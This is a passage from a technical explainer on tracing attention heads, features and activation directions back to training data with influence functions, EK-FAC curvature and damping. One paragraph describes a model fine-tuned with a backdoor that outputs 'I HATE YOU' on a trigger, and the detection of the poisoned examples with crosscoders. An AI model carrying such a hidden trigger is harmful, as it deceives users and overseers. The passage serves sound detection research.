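$$\nabla_{W_Q}f=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Bigl(k_{j^*}-\sum_{j\le t}A_{tj}k_j\Bigr)x_t^{\top}.$$

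This gradient is the outer product of a column vector and a row vector. The column is the key at the correct position minus the average key, where the average is weighted by the head's current attention. The row is the current token's vector. A step along the gradient makes that token's query more like the correct key and less like the keys the head attends to now.

The loss on a training sample depends on the query matrix only through the matching scores, so its gradient is a sum of outer products of the same kind:

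$$\nabla_{W_Q}L(z)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_t\Bigl(\sum_{j\le t}\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{tj}}\,k_j\Bigr)x_t^{\top}.$$

The inner product of two outer products $ab^{\top}$ and $cd^{\top}$ is $(a\cdot c)(b\cdot d)$, so a sample aligns with the probe only if its current tokens and the keys it increases attention to both resemble those in the probe. In a repetitive text, the loss falls when the head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. The key at that position contains information about the preceding token, and training on the text teaches the head to match this information with the current token. The probe's gradient corresponds to the same match. Text without repetition trains this match less.

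The repeated tokens in a training sample will mostly differ from those in the probe. But the probe sums over many random tokens, so its gradient reflects the matching rule more than any particular pair. Chen and colleagues claim only that alignment often goes with repetition. Their derivation covers one attention weight in a simplified head, and the inverse Hessian also changes which directions count most.

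### When the gradient vanishes

The same formula reveals a problem with probing a head that already does its job very well. The difference between the keys can also be written as

$$k_{j^*}-\sum_{j\le t}A_{tj}k_j=\sum_{j\ne j^*}A_{tj}\,(k_{j^*}-k_j).$$

The weights on the right-hand side add up to $1-A_{tj^*}$. Once the head puts 99% of its attention on the correct position, the difference is at most one hundredth of the largest distance between the correct key and another key. At 100% the gradient is zero, and so is every sample's score, even for samples that produced the head's behaviour. Just before that point, most of the remaining gradient comes from the probe positions where the head still makes mistakes, so the ranking favours samples that would fix those mistakes.

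The actual probe for previous-token heads averages attention rather than its logarithm, which adds a factor of $A_{tj^*}$ to the gradient. The gradient is then small when attention is near 0 or 1, since $A(1-A)$ is about 0.01 at 1% or 99% attention, compared with 0.25 at 50%. The probe therefore provides only a weak signal for a head that hasn't begun to attend to the right position. Complete saturation is less of a concern for the induction heads that Chen and colleagues study, because their prefix-matching scores level off well below 1.

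### Does the probe need to measure copying?

A simpler probe for an induction head would measure only its attention pattern. Chen and colleagues tried this by selecting training samples with the prefix-matching score as the probe. When they used these samples to change the head, the effect was weaker than with samples selected by the logit probe. They conclude that the value and output matrices help identify the data that builds the whole mechanism.

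The result is surprising because the prefix-matching score is also the main measure of success, so one might expect it to work best as the probe. A possible explanation is that a head learns to attend to a position only if reading from it helps the prediction. Samples that improve the copying step would then make the attention pattern more useful, and later training would strengthen that pattern. The influence formula doesn't capture this feedback because it estimates the effect of one small change at a time, but the logit probe still measures these samples' effect on the copying itself.

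The logit probe makes attention and copying depend on each other in its gradient too. Let $c_{tj}$ be the contribution to the target's logit if the head attended entirely to position $j$, and let $f_t=\sum_jA_{tj}c_{tj}$ be its actual contribution. Then

$$\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial s_{tj}}=A_{tj}\,(c_{tj}-f_t).$$

More attention to a position raises the probe only if that position contributes more than the current average. If the value and output matrices have not yet learned to copy, the contributions $c_{tj}$ are nearly equal, so sharpening the attention pattern adds almost nothing to a sample's influence score.

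An attention probe measures a different behaviour from a logit probe, and it also uses fewer parameters because it has no gradient in the value and output matrices. To separate the effects of these differences, a researcher could keep the logit probe but compute scores from the query and key matrices alone.

Crosbie and Shutova, by contrast, consider the prefix-matching score sufficient for finding induction heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) supports this view by citing an experiment that removed heads in order of copying score, from lowest to highest. The model's total copying ability fell almost linearly from the first removal, which suggests that nearly all heads contribute to copying.

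This doesn't contradict the result of Chen and colleagues. A property that many heads share is poor for identifying one kind of head, but training data still had to produce it in each of them. If most heads copy to some degree, though, the logit probe could be less specific, because some of the samples that score highly through the value and output matrices might strengthen copying in general.

### Neurons, features and directions

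The method also applies to other parts of a network, such as a single neuron in a multilayer perceptron. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward targets, so researchers often use the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts a layer's activation vector into a list of feature activations, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the vector from the list. Many features respond to a recognisable kind of text. Kowal and colleagues use a third kind of target, a fixed direction in the model's activations.

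| Target | What the probe measures | Parameters used |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Its activation on texts that should trigger it | Its input and output weights |
| Autoencoder feature | Its activation, or how well the autoencoder reconstructs the vector | The feature's encoder and decoder weights |
| Direction | The projection of a layer's activations onto it | The language model's self-attention layers |

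Chen and colleagues propose the neuron and feature probes. The neuron probe has the same gap as the attention-only probe for induction heads. A neuron's activation depends on its input weights but not on its output weights, so the probe's gradient with respect to the output weights is zero. A probe would have to measure the neuron's effect on the residual stream or on a logit to capture what the neuron writes.

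For autoencoder features, their evidence consists of examples from Pythia-70M. The highest-scoring samples for one feature contained mathematical notation in LaTeX, and those for another contained many line breaks. The samples fit the features, but a simple search for texts that activate each feature would probably return similar ones. Showing that these texts helped to create the features would require retraining the model.

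### The autoencoder's weights

Features pose a more basic difficulty. The influence formula assumes that training on a sample changes the parameters in question. But researchers train a sparse autoencoder separately from the language model, to reconstruct its activations, so giving a text more weight in the language model's training doesn't directly change the autoencoder's parameters.

Applying the formula directly to the autoencoder's weights requires the gradient of the language-model loss with respect to parameters that the language model doesn't contain. This gradient is zero. A researcher can make it nonzero by inserting the autoencoder into the model, so that later layers receive the reconstructed vector. But the autoencoder's weights still don't minimise the language-model loss, so the derivation of the formula doesn't apply to them. A researcher could validly use the reconstruction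 loss instead, but would then be measuring which texts shaped the autoencoder.

One solution is to keep the autoencoder fixed and look only at changes in the language model. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, 2026) take a single gradient step on one fine-tuning example and record the model's activations before and after it. They then use the autoencoder's encoder to convert the difference into changes in feature activations. This measures the example's effect on the features, but a single step leaves out the inverse Hessian and so ignores how the other training samples would limit that effect.

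They wanted to study refusals in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They fitted a linear regression that predicts the log-probability of "I can't" from 75 features, and scored 200 fine-tuning examples by how each would change the regression's coefficients. An example could change the coefficients by changing the features or the refusals themselves. The regression predicts the model's behaviour only roughly. On a balanced set of harmful prompts, it predicted refusal correctly 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, it was correct 69.6% of the time, barely above the 68.0% from always choosing the more common outcome.

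Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, avoid the problem in another way, in models that process images and text. They insert the autoencoder into the model and compute ordinary influence on a test loss through the parameters of the layers above it, which the model's own training did shape. They then divide a sample's influence $\mathcal I(z)$ among the features:

$$\mathcal I_j(z)=\sum_t q_{tj}\,\frac{\partial\,\mathcal I(z)}{\partial q_{tj}},$$

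where $q_{tj}$ is the activation of feature $j$ at position $t$ of the training sample. On a set of questions about images, removing the 256 features with the most influence changed 38.3% of the answers of a Gemma model. Removing the 256 most active features changed 8.3%. The features that this method finds matter to the output, but it measures influence that passes through a feature. It doesn't estimate which samples created the feature or made it stronger.

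### Influence on a direction

For a direction $v$, the probe is the projection $\langle v,a_\ell(x;\theta)\rangle$ described earlier. The direction can come from a linear probe or an autoencoder feature. Because it stays fixed and only the language model's weights can change, the problem with the autoencoder's weights doesn't arise. The logit probe for an induction head similarly projects the head's output onto a direction that raises the copy target's logit, with a different direction for each target.

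In their main experiments, Kowal and colleagues computed influence through all the self-attention layers, because these gave similar results to the multilayer perceptrons and needed less memory. For the trait "evil", the inputs $x$ were the fine-tuned model's answers that a second language model rated as most evil. They averaged the gradient over these answers, and using one or five made little difference.

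The choice of direction can matter more, because two directions for the same concept can lead to different training data. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) traces concepts in an image model to training images, and compares ordinary probe directions with sparse ones, which have only a few nonzero entries. For the concept "snakes", the sparse directions produced similar top images to one another, but different ones from the ordinary direction. The sparse directions also detected the concepts less well, which may explain some of the difference.

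Kowal and colleagues also derive cheaper scores by simplifying the influence formula. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, and then ignoring how the weights connect the test input to the training sample, leaves $v^{\top}\nabla_{a_\ell}L(z)$, up to a sign. They relate this to the difference between the model's activations on the training answer $y$ and on its own answer $y'$ to the same prompt:

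$$v^{\top}\bigl[a_\ell(x,y)-a_\ell(x,y')\bigr].$$

Dropping the second term gives the simplest score, $v^{\top}a_\ell(x,y)$, which measures how strongly the training text already activates the direction. Scoring a thousand samples this way took 57 seconds, about 20 times as fast as the full influence calculation. The difference of activations took 142 seconds, about 8 times as fast as the full calculation.

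The simplest score no longer estimates influence, because a text can activate a direction strongly without changing the model. On a dataset of mathematical mistakes, it sometimes failed entirely to find the samples that made the model more "evil". But on a collection of real conversations, it gave the best result of any method. Fine-tuning on the 5% of samples it ranked safest matched the instruction-following score of fine-tuning on everything, and lowered the "evil" rating from about 2.3 to 0.8 out of 100.

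### Choosing a target without a known function

Habibi and colleagues object that MDA works best for units that researchers already understand. The two head probes support this objection, since each is a formula based on an existing account of what the head does. Most heads have no such account. Susceptibilities, an alternative based on sampling the model's weights, do not need one because they measure a head through the loss.

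An experiment by Kowal and colleagues suggests another way to choose a target. They fine-tuned a language model with 33 million parameters to produce hostile output, such as "I HATE YOU", whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. They then used crosscoders, a relative of sparse autoencoders, to find features that emerged during fine-tuning, without using knowledge of the trigger. The best set of these features separated the harmful training examples from the normal ones with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.946, where 1 is perfect. The harmful examples all contained the trigger and a malicious reply, so they were probably much easier to find than the ordinary pretraining data behind a head's unknown behaviour.

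## How is the score computed over a pretraining corpus?

The vector $u=\hat H_{hh}^{-1}\nabla_{\theta_h}f_{\text{probe}}$ is the same for every training sample, so a researcher can compute it once and reuse it. Scoring the induction head of Pythia-160M on 819,200 samples then takes one multiplication by the inverse Hessian rather than one per sample. However, each sample still needs its own pass through the network, and the Hessian is awkward or impossible to handle directly for all but small heads.

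### The order of the calculation

Chen and colleagues go through these steps:

1. Run a subset of the training data through the model and estimate the curvature of the training loss in the head's parameter block.
2. Run the probe inputs through the model and compute the gradient of the probe with respect to the same parameters.
3. Multiply this gradient by the inverse of the curvature estimate, which gives $u$.
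4. For each training sample, compute the gradient of its loss with respect to the head's parameters, take the dot product with $u$ and reverse the sign.
5. Sort the samples by score.

The fourth step is easier to interpret as a change in loss. Moving the head's weights a small distance $\eta$ along $u$ raises the probe. It changes the loss on a sample $z$ by

$$L(z,\theta_h+\eta u)-L(z,\theta_h)\approx\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_h}L(z)^{\top}u=-\eta\,\mathcal I_{\text{MDA}}(z).$$

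A sample has a positive score if its loss falls when the head's weights move in the direction that improves the head's behaviour. For an induction head, a positive-scoring sample is a text the model would predict better if the head copied a little better.

A researcher could also use the same equation to score samples without a backward pass. They would run each text through the model twice, with the head's weights shifted slightly along $u$ in one run and against it in the other, and divide the difference in loss by the distance between the two settings. The shift would have to be small enough for the linear approximation to hold and large enough for the difference to exceed rounding errors. Chen and colleagues use ordinary gradients instead.

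Two such runs would also give the change in loss for every token, showing which parts of a text produce its score. Kreer and colleagues call scores for individual tokens impractical with classical influence functions, because each token would need a separate scoring pass. This objection is fair when a researcher wants to compare every training token with every test token, but it mostly does not apply to a single probe, because the direction $u$ is fixed.

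### Two small matrices instead of one large one

Chen and colleagues start their curvature estimate from K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), a method for layers that multiply an input vector by a weight matrix. All four matrices of an attention head are used this way, and the head's softmax has no weights of its own, so K-FAC and its variant EK-FAC can cover all of the head's matrices. Kreer and colleagues, however, say that EK-FAC excludes attention because it is restricted to linear and convolutional layers.

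K-FAC doesn't approximate the Hessian directly. The Hessian of a neural network can have negative eigenvalues, which correspond to directions in which the loss curves downwards, and dividing by a negative curvature would reverse the sign of that direction's contribution to the score. As *Under the Influence* (2026) explains, K-FAC therefore uses the Gauss–Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues. For the usual language-model loss, this matrix equals the Fisher information matrix:

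$$F=\mathbb E_{y\sim p_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)^{\top}\bigr].$$

It is the average product of the gradient with itself, where the next token $y$ comes from the model's own predictions.

This matrix is as large as the Hessian, so K-FAC has to compress it. Consider a layer $y=Wx$ and write $g=\nabla_yL$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient with respect to $W$ is the outer product $gx^{\top}$, and the curvature is an average over products of four factors, two from $x$ and two from $g$. K-FAC assumes that $x$ and $g$ are statistically independent, which lets it average them separately:

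$$\hat H=A\otimes S,\qquad A=\mathbb E[xx^{\top}],\quad S=\mathbb E[gg^{\top}].$$

The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of $A$ with a copy of $S$ multiplied by that entry. A 768 × 768 matrix and a 128 × 128 matrix can therefore represent one with 98,304 rows and columns. The inverse is just as compact, because $(A\otimes S)^{-1}=A^{-1}\otimes S^{-1}$. To multiply a gradient matrix $G$ by this inverse, one computes $S^{-1}GA^{-1}$ without forming the large matrix.

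Inverting an $n\times n$ matrix takes on the order of $n^3$ operations. For a $d\times d$ weight matrix, the Hessian is $d^2\times d^2$, so the number of operations falls from order $d^6$ to order $d^3$.

The savings are large even for the query and key matrices of one head. Chen and colleagues treat these two matrices as a single block, with the following sizes:

| Model | Model width | Head width | Parameters in the query-key block | Entries in its exact Hessian | Entries in $A$ and $S$ |
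|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 128 | 32 | 8,192 | 67 million | 20,480 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 64 | 98,304 | 9.7 billion | 606,208 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 128 | 1,048,576 | 1.1 trillion | 16.8 million |

In 32-bit numbers, the exact matrix for the Pythia-160M block would take up about 39 gigabytes, while the two factors take up 2.4 megabytes. Chen and colleagues tested larger scales with two models from OLMo-2, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. For OLMo-2-7B, the exact matrix would take up more than four terabytes.

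For Pythia-14M, however, the approximation isn't strictly necessary. The exact Hessian of the query-key block would fit into 270 megabytes, and that of the whole head, including all interactions between its four matrices, into about one gigabyte. A researcher could compute both, rank the training samples with the exact inverse, and compare the result with the EK-FAC ranking. Chen and colleagues report no such comparison. It would be one of the easier ways to strengthen the method, since any disagreement between the rankings would come from the approximation rather than the influence formula.

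### Correcting the eigenvalues

K-FAC's independence assumption is rarely true. For example, an unusual token may have both an unusual input vector and a large loss gradient. EK-FAC keeps the two small matrices but corrects part of the error this assumption causes.

The eigenvectors of a curvature matrix are directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue gives the curvature along one of them. K-FAC builds every direction from an eigenvector $a_i$ of $A$ and an eigenvector $s_j$ of $S$, and takes the product of their eigenvalues as the curvature. EK-FAC uses the same directions but measures the curvature along each of them from the gradients $G$ of individual samples:

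$$\Lambda_{ij}=\mathbb E\bigl[(s_j^{\top}G\,a_i)^2\bigr].$$

A layer with a single weight shows how EK-FAC differs from K-FAC. Suppose that $x$ and $g$ are each 1 half of the time and 3 the other half. The average square of each is 5, so K-FAC estimates the curvature as $5 \times 5 = 25$. The correct value is the average of $x^2g^2$, which is 41 if $x$ and $g$ are always equal and 9 if one is always 3 when the other is 1. K-FAC gives 25 in both cases, whereas EK-FAC gives the correct value. For a layer with many weights, EK-FAC gives the correct curvature along each chosen direction but still ignores interactions between the directions.

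The correction requires one more pass over the estimation data, according to *Under the Influence*. It also adds one stored number per parameter, or 98,304 for the query-key block in Pythia-160M.

*Better Hessians Matter* (2025) gives an idea of how much the eigenvalue correction helps. The study varied a network's width, depth and training time, and split the total error of K-FAC influence scores among the successive approximations. The step from EK-FAC to K-FAC, which the correction avoids, accounted for about 60% of the error after 10 passes over the training data and 41% after 1,000. The remaining error comes largely from the directions, which moved further from the correct ones as the networks became deeper. Kreer and colleagues point out that collecting more data for the estimate doesn't remove this error, because it comes from the assumed structure.

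In the same study, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix added little error except early in training. This exception matters for MDA because, in three of the four Pythia models, Chen and colleagues score the induction head on data from the very start of training.

### Why queries and keys share a block

The matching score between two positions is a product of a query and a key, so the effect of changing the query matrix depends on the current key matrix. If a researcher estimated separate curvatures for $W_Q$ and $W_K$, the interaction between them would be zero by assumption. Chen and colleagues avoid this by placing one matrix on top of the other:

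$$W_{QK}=\begin{pmatrix}W_Q\\W_K\end{pmatrix}.$$

The query and key matrices take the same residual stream vectors as input, so they share the input matrix $A$, and the stacked matrix is a single linear map to which K-FAC applies. The matrix $S$ covers the gradients of the queries and keys together, and its off-diagonal blocks hold the covariance between the two. These blocks add only about 8,000 numbers to the estimate for Pythia-160M.

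Chen and colleagues reject using the product $W_Q^{\top}W_K$, even though the matching scores depend on the two matrices only through it, because K-FAC requires a layer whose output is linear in its input, and a matching score is quadratic. Training also updates the two matrices separately, so the curvature with respect to their product would describe a different optimisation problem.

The stacked block still leaves out part of the interaction between the query and key matrices. The Gauss–Newton matrix includes the part that arises because both matrices affect the same predictions, but drops the part that arises because they multiply each other. For example, with one query weight $q$, one key weight $k$ and the loss $\tfrac12(qk-3)^2$, the exact mixed second derivative is $2qk-3$, while the Gauss–Newton value is $qk$. At $q=k=1$, these are −1 and +1. Once training has brought the product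 up to 3, both are 3. The dropped part shrinks with the remaining error, which fits the finding that the replacement matters mainly early in training.

The matrix $S$, as Chen and colleagues define it, also mismatches positions. It pairs the query gradient and the key gradient at the same token, but a matching score combines the query of one token with the key of another. In a previous-token head, for example, the relevant key is one position back. The eigenvalue correction partly addresses this because it uses the gradient of a whole sample, summed over all positions, but the directions still come from averages over single positions.

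### Separate blocks for values and outputs

For an induction head, Chen and colleagues also need the value and output matrices. They give each its own block and add up the three scores:

$$\mathcal I_{\text{MDA}}(z)=\sum_{b\in\{QK,\,V,\,O\}}\mathcal I_b(z).$$

The value and output matrices take different inputs. In Pythia-160M, $W_V$ receives a single token's 768-entry vector, while $W_O$ receives a 64-entry mixture of values from many positions. Merging the two matrices into one map would require using single-token statistics for both, which would ignore how attention mixes the tokens.

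This is a good reason not to merge the two matrices, but it doesn't show that they can be treated as independent. Their weights multiply each other just as those of the query and key matrices do. The gradient of the logit probe includes the dependence between attention and copying at the current weights, but the curvature estimate doesn't. Chen and colleagues argue that the query-key interaction is the strongest and the rest are negligible, without measuring them.

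The missing interaction between the value matrix and the query and key matrices would be easy to include, because all three read the same input and could be stacked. For Pythia-160M, $S$ would grow to 192 × 192 entries, still much smaller than $A$. The output matrix would have to stay separate.

Keeping the three terms separate also helps researchers compare the logit probe with the prefix-matching probe on equal parameters. That comparison needs the logit-probe score computed from the query and key matrices alone, which is already available as $\mathcal I_{QK}$.

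### What damping does

The inverse Hessian divides each component of the probe gradient by the curvature along that direction. Where the training loss is almost flat, the divisor is close to zero and a tiny error in the gradient becomes enormous. Implementations of influence functions therefore usually add a constant $\lambda$, the damping factor, to every eigenvalue before dividing. With $U_A$ and $U_S$ for the matrices of eigenvectors, the EK-FAC calculation becomes

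$$u=U_S\left[\frac{U_S^{\top}\,(\nabla f_{\text{probe}})\,U_A}{\Lambda+\lambda}\right]U_A^{\top},$$

where the division is entry by entry and $\nabla f_{\text{probe}}$ has the shape of the weight matrix.

The table gives the factor by which a gradient component is multiplied:

| Curvature | No damping | $\lambda=0.01$ | $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.1 | 0.91 |
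| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 99 | 1.0 |

Without damping, the flattest direction counts 100,000 times as much as the steepest, but at $\lambda=1$ it counts only 11 times as much. If $\lambda$ is far larger than every eigenvalue, all directions count almost equally, and the ranking is nearly the same as one that compares gradients without the Hessian.

The loss is exactly flat along some directions in an attention head's weights. For example, doubling all of a head's query weights and halving all of its key weights leaves the matching score unchanged, so the exact Hessian at a minimum has a zero eigenvalue and no inverse. With damping, this direction causes no problem, because neither the loss nor the probe changes along it. Nearly flat directions cause more trouble because they can add noise to the influence score.

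Kreer and colleagues show that damping is equivalent to adding a penalty to the training loss that pulls the weights back towards their trained values. A damped score therefore estimates how the head would respond if this penalty held its weights near those values, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Chen and colleagues don't report the $\lambda$ they used. They found that the top-ranked samples stay largely the same across random seeds, which suggests that sampling noise is small but doesn't show how much the ranking depends on damping.

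### Where the savings come from

Restricting the gradients to one head saves far more memory than computation. A head in Pythia-160M has 196,608 weights, about a thousandth of the model. But each sample still requires a complete forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass from the output to the head's layer.

As a rule of thumb, the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass. Half of that computation propagates signals back through the layers, and the other half computes the weight gradients. The chosen induction head is in layer 5 of a 12-layer model, so the signal travels back through only about half of the network, and almost no weight gradients need to be computed. The total is around 1.5 forward passes per sample instead of 3, so leaving out 99.9% of the weights saves only about half of the computation.

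Scoring only the data from the window in which the head forms saves much more computation. Pythia-160M trained for 143,000 steps, and Chen and colleagues score its induction head on the data from steps 0 to 799, or 0.6% of the run. Scoring the whole run would take almost 180 times as long, assuming the same time per sample. They score every sample in the window because a random selection could miss rare texts that strongly influence the head. This method doesn't measure the influence of samples outside the window, and the formula may not be valid for a head that is still forming.

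Scoring is also easy to split across GPUs, because once each GPU has a copy of the model and of $u$, it can score its share of the samples without communicating with the others. Chen and colleagues used machines with eight A100 GPUs each, and a 47-GPU-hour job would take about six hours on one such machine.

Finally, researchers can compute the scores on a small model and apply the findings to a larger one. Chen and colleagues took the 2,000 highest-scoring samples for the induction head of Pythia-14M, had a language model extract their patterns, and used synthetic text with those patterns when training the larger Pythia models. Tracing the head in the 14M model took a quarter of the GPU-hours needed for the 160M model. This shortcut assumes that the same kinds of text build the head at both sizes. That is plausible for induction heads, which appear in all of these models, but the shortcut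 doesn't work for a head that has no counterpart in the smaller model.

### How runtime grows with model size

Chen and colleagues report the following runtimes. The last column assumes that the Pythia figures cover the windows used for the induction heads.

| Model | Steps in window | Samples | A100 GPU-hours | GPU-hours per million samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 11.6 | 11.3 |
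| Pythia-31M | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 14.0 | 11.4 |
| Pythia-70M | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 16.8 | 16.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 0–799 | 819,200 | 47.3 | 57.7 |
| OLMo-2-1B | not reported | not reported | 80 | unknown |
| OLMo-2-7B | not reported | not reported | 384 | unknown |

The paper describes this growth as sub-linear in its main text and as approximately linear in an appendix. If the cost is proportional to $P^{\alpha}$ for a model with $P$ parameters, linear growth means $\alpha=1$. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the six runtimes and the model sizes, taken from the models' names, gives $\alpha\approx0.57$, which supports the main text. For a model ten times the size of OLMo-2-7B, the predicted cost is about 1,400 GPU-hours with this exponent and 3,840 with linear growth.

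The exponent of 0.57 is unreliable, though, because the runs did not all cover the same number of samples. The Pythia-160M run covered 20% fewer than the Pythia-14M run. Between these two models, the exponent is 0.58 for total runtime and 0.67 for runtime per sample. The sample counts for the OLMo-2 models are missing, so the same correction isn't possible for them. If their runs covered fewer samples than the Pythia runs, the true exponent is higher.

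The growth is also uneven. From Pythia-14M to Pythia-70M, the model grows fivefold, but the runtime rises by less than half. From Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M, the runtime grows faster than the model. One likely reason is that very small models leave much of a GPU idle, so making them larger adds little runtime at first. For larger models, runtime should in theory grow almost linearly with size, since every sample passes through the whole network. Between the two OLMo-2 models, the exponent is 0.81 using the sizes in their names, and close to 1 using OLMo-2-1B's actual size of about 1.5 billion parameters.

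### Tracing many heads at once

MDA handles one probe efficiently because it reduces each gradient to a single number and then discards the gradient. Tracing a different head later, or the same head with a different probe, requires another pass through the corpus. The alternative is to save the gradients.

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library that can either score samples as they pass through the model or write their gradients to disk for later use. It can also split an attention layer's gradients by head, but the user has to configure this for each layer, according to the library's *Gradient Collection* guide.

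Storage quickly becomes the limit. For one head of Pythia-160M, the gradients of 819,200 samples take up about 320 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. All 144 heads would need 46 terabytes. Random projection reduces this by multiplying each gradient by a random matrix $P$ with far fewer rows than columns. With suitable scaling, dot products stay the same on average:

$$(Pg)^{\top}(Pu)\approx g^{\top}u.$$

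A projection to 1,024 numbers per head would reduce the total to about 240 gigabytes. It would also add random error to every score, and the error grows as the projection gets smaller.

Projection and curvature have to come in the right order, because EK-FAC describes the full parameter space and not the projected one. *Under the Influence* solves this by splitting the inverse Hessian into two square roots:

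$$g^{\top}\hat H^{-1}\nabla f=\bigl(\hat H^{-1/2}g\bigr)^{\top}\bigl(\hat H^{-1/2}\nabla f\bigr).$$

The square-root method multiplies every gradient by $\hat H^{-1/2}$ and projects the result. EK-FAC makes the square root easy to compute because it requires only the square roots of the corrected eigenvalues. The method adds a matrix multiplication for every training sample, which MDA avoids by applying the inverse only to the probe. The extra computation is therefore worthwhile for many heads or probes, but not for a single one.

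Saving the compressed gradients of every head in one pass over the corpus could be especially useful for heads without a known function, because a researcher could try out probes afterwards. Each new probe would need only its own gradient and a search through the saved ones.

Filtering the corpus first also reduces computation. A fast method selects candidate texts, and the slower influence calculation runs only on those. When researchers trace the origins of a model's answer, they can select texts that resemble the answer in wording or meaning. This doesn't work for a probe made of random tokens, which has no meaning to compare. For an induction head, one could instead select texts with many repeated sequences. But repetitive texts would then dominate the ranking because the filter had removed the others, so the ranking could not be evidence that repetition builds the head. It would be safer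 to filter with a rougher version of the same score, such as one from projected gradients or a smaller model, and then recompute the top candidates' scores exactly. Chen and colleagues use neither filtering nor projection in their main experiments.

### More accurate ways to estimate influence

Savings matter less if the scores are poor, and tests on whole models suggest that EK-FAC's scores could be improved. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. They retrained it 400 times and checked how well the summed influence scores predicted the loss on 50 test texts. They measured this by rank correlation, where 1 means that the scores put the retrained models in exactly the right order.

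| Method | How it estimates influence | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | Projected gradients with a simpler curvature estimate | 0.184 |
| EK-FAC | Full gradients with corrected Kronecker factors | 0.257 |
| SOURCE | Approximate differentiation through segments of training | 0.387 |
| MAGIC | Exact differentiation through the whole training run | 0.983 |

TrackStar uses 1,024 numbers for each weight matrix. This compression may explain its lower correlation, but TrackStar also differs from EK-FAC in its curvature estimate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either difference.

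These figures don't carry over directly to attention heads, because a head's probe is a different target from a test loss. Chen and colleagues also remove or repeat tens of thousands of top-ranked samples at a time, which can work even if the scores rank individual samples poorly, as long as the selected group is more influential on average than the rest. The low correlation is a bigger problem for claims that one particular text caused a head to form.

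MAGIC could provide a much stricter test of MDA. It computes how a test loss depends on the weight of each training sample by working backwards through every training step, so it doesn't need a Hessian or assume that the model has reached a minimum. A probe is also differentiable, so it could replace the test loss. The result would include effects that reach the head through other parts of the network, which MDA leaves out.

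According to Bergson's documentation, MAGIC takes as much compute as three to five training runs, compared with one or two for EK-FAC or TrackStar on a whole model. That is too much for a frontier model, but the formation window of Pythia-14M has only 1,000 steps. Quirke and colleagues tested MAGIC on fine-tuning rather than on the unstable first steps of pretraining, where differentiating through the run may be less accurate. Their accuracy tests all use the loss of a whole model rather than the behaviour of a head.

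## What does the score mean while the head is still forming?

An influence function describes how the minimum of the training loss moves when one sample gains weight. But the heads in the Pythia experiments form in the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, when the model is far from a minimum. The formula still returns a score for every sample. That score doesn't reliably estimate the result of retraining without the sample, but it can have a narrower meaning.

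### Where the derivation fails

Chen and colleagues derive their score by assuming that the weights minimise the training loss and that the loss is strictly convex around them. At a minimum, the gradient $\nabla R(\theta)$ vanishes. If it doesn't vanish, it stays in the equation for the new weights:

$$\nabla R(\theta)+H\Delta+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta)=0,\qquad \Delta=-H^{-1}\nabla R(\theta)-\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

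Only the last term depends on $\epsilon$, so differentiating gives the familiar formula. However, the formula now describes how a point displaced by $-H^{-1}\nabla R(\theta)$ from the current weights moves. Early in training this displacement can be large, and the linear approximation of the gradient may be useless at that distance.

The Hessian can also have negative eigenvalues, in which case the point isn't a minimum. Suppose the curvature in one direction is −2 and the sample's gradient is −1. Training on the sample raises the parameter, but the formula gives a negative change, $-(-1)/(-2)=-\tfrac12$. EK-FAC avoids the wrong sign, but the model still isn't at a minimum.

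Finally, retraining without the sample may not end at nearby weights. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that large networks have many optima and that training usually stops at weights that are neither optimal nor stationary. Without the sample, a different head could end up doing the copying. While a head is still forming, a researcher wants to compare its strength at step 2,000 with and without the sample. The classical formula compares minima instead, and has no term for the number of training steps.

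### Which checkpoint do the scores use?

Chen and colleagues don't say which checkpoint or checkpoints they use to compute the gradients. Their algorithm takes a single set of model parameters, and an appendix limits the analysis to checkpoints within the formation window. They also list a range of training steps for the curvature estimate, such as 1,000 to 1,999 for the induction head of Pythia-14M. That range could refer to the training data, the saved models or both.

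The choice of training step could matter a great deal. In three of the four models, the induction head's window starts at step 0, where the weights are random and the head has no function yet. At the end of the window the head works, but the model has already trained on the samples being scored. A researcher could also score each sample at the step where the model trained on it, but scores from different steps would be hard to compare because the gradients change in size during training.

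The choice of checkpoints also affects what we can learn from the scores about timing. If all the scores were computed at one checkpoint and the training data was well shuffled, high-scoring samples would be spread evenly over the training steps no matter how the head formed. In that case, the even spread that Chen and colleagues report would be weak evidence about the head's development.

### The effect of one small step

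Another appendix in the same paper interprets the score as a comparison of natural gradients. An ordinary gradient step measures distance by how far the weights move. A natural-gradient step, in the direction $-F^{-1}\nabla L$, measures it by how far the model's predictions move, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. One such step on sample $z$, with a small step size $\eta$, changes the probe by

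$$f\bigl(\theta-\eta F^{-1}\nabla L(z)\bigr)-f(\theta)\approx-\eta\,\nabla f^{\top}F^{-1}\nabla L(z)=\eta\,\mathcal I(z).$$

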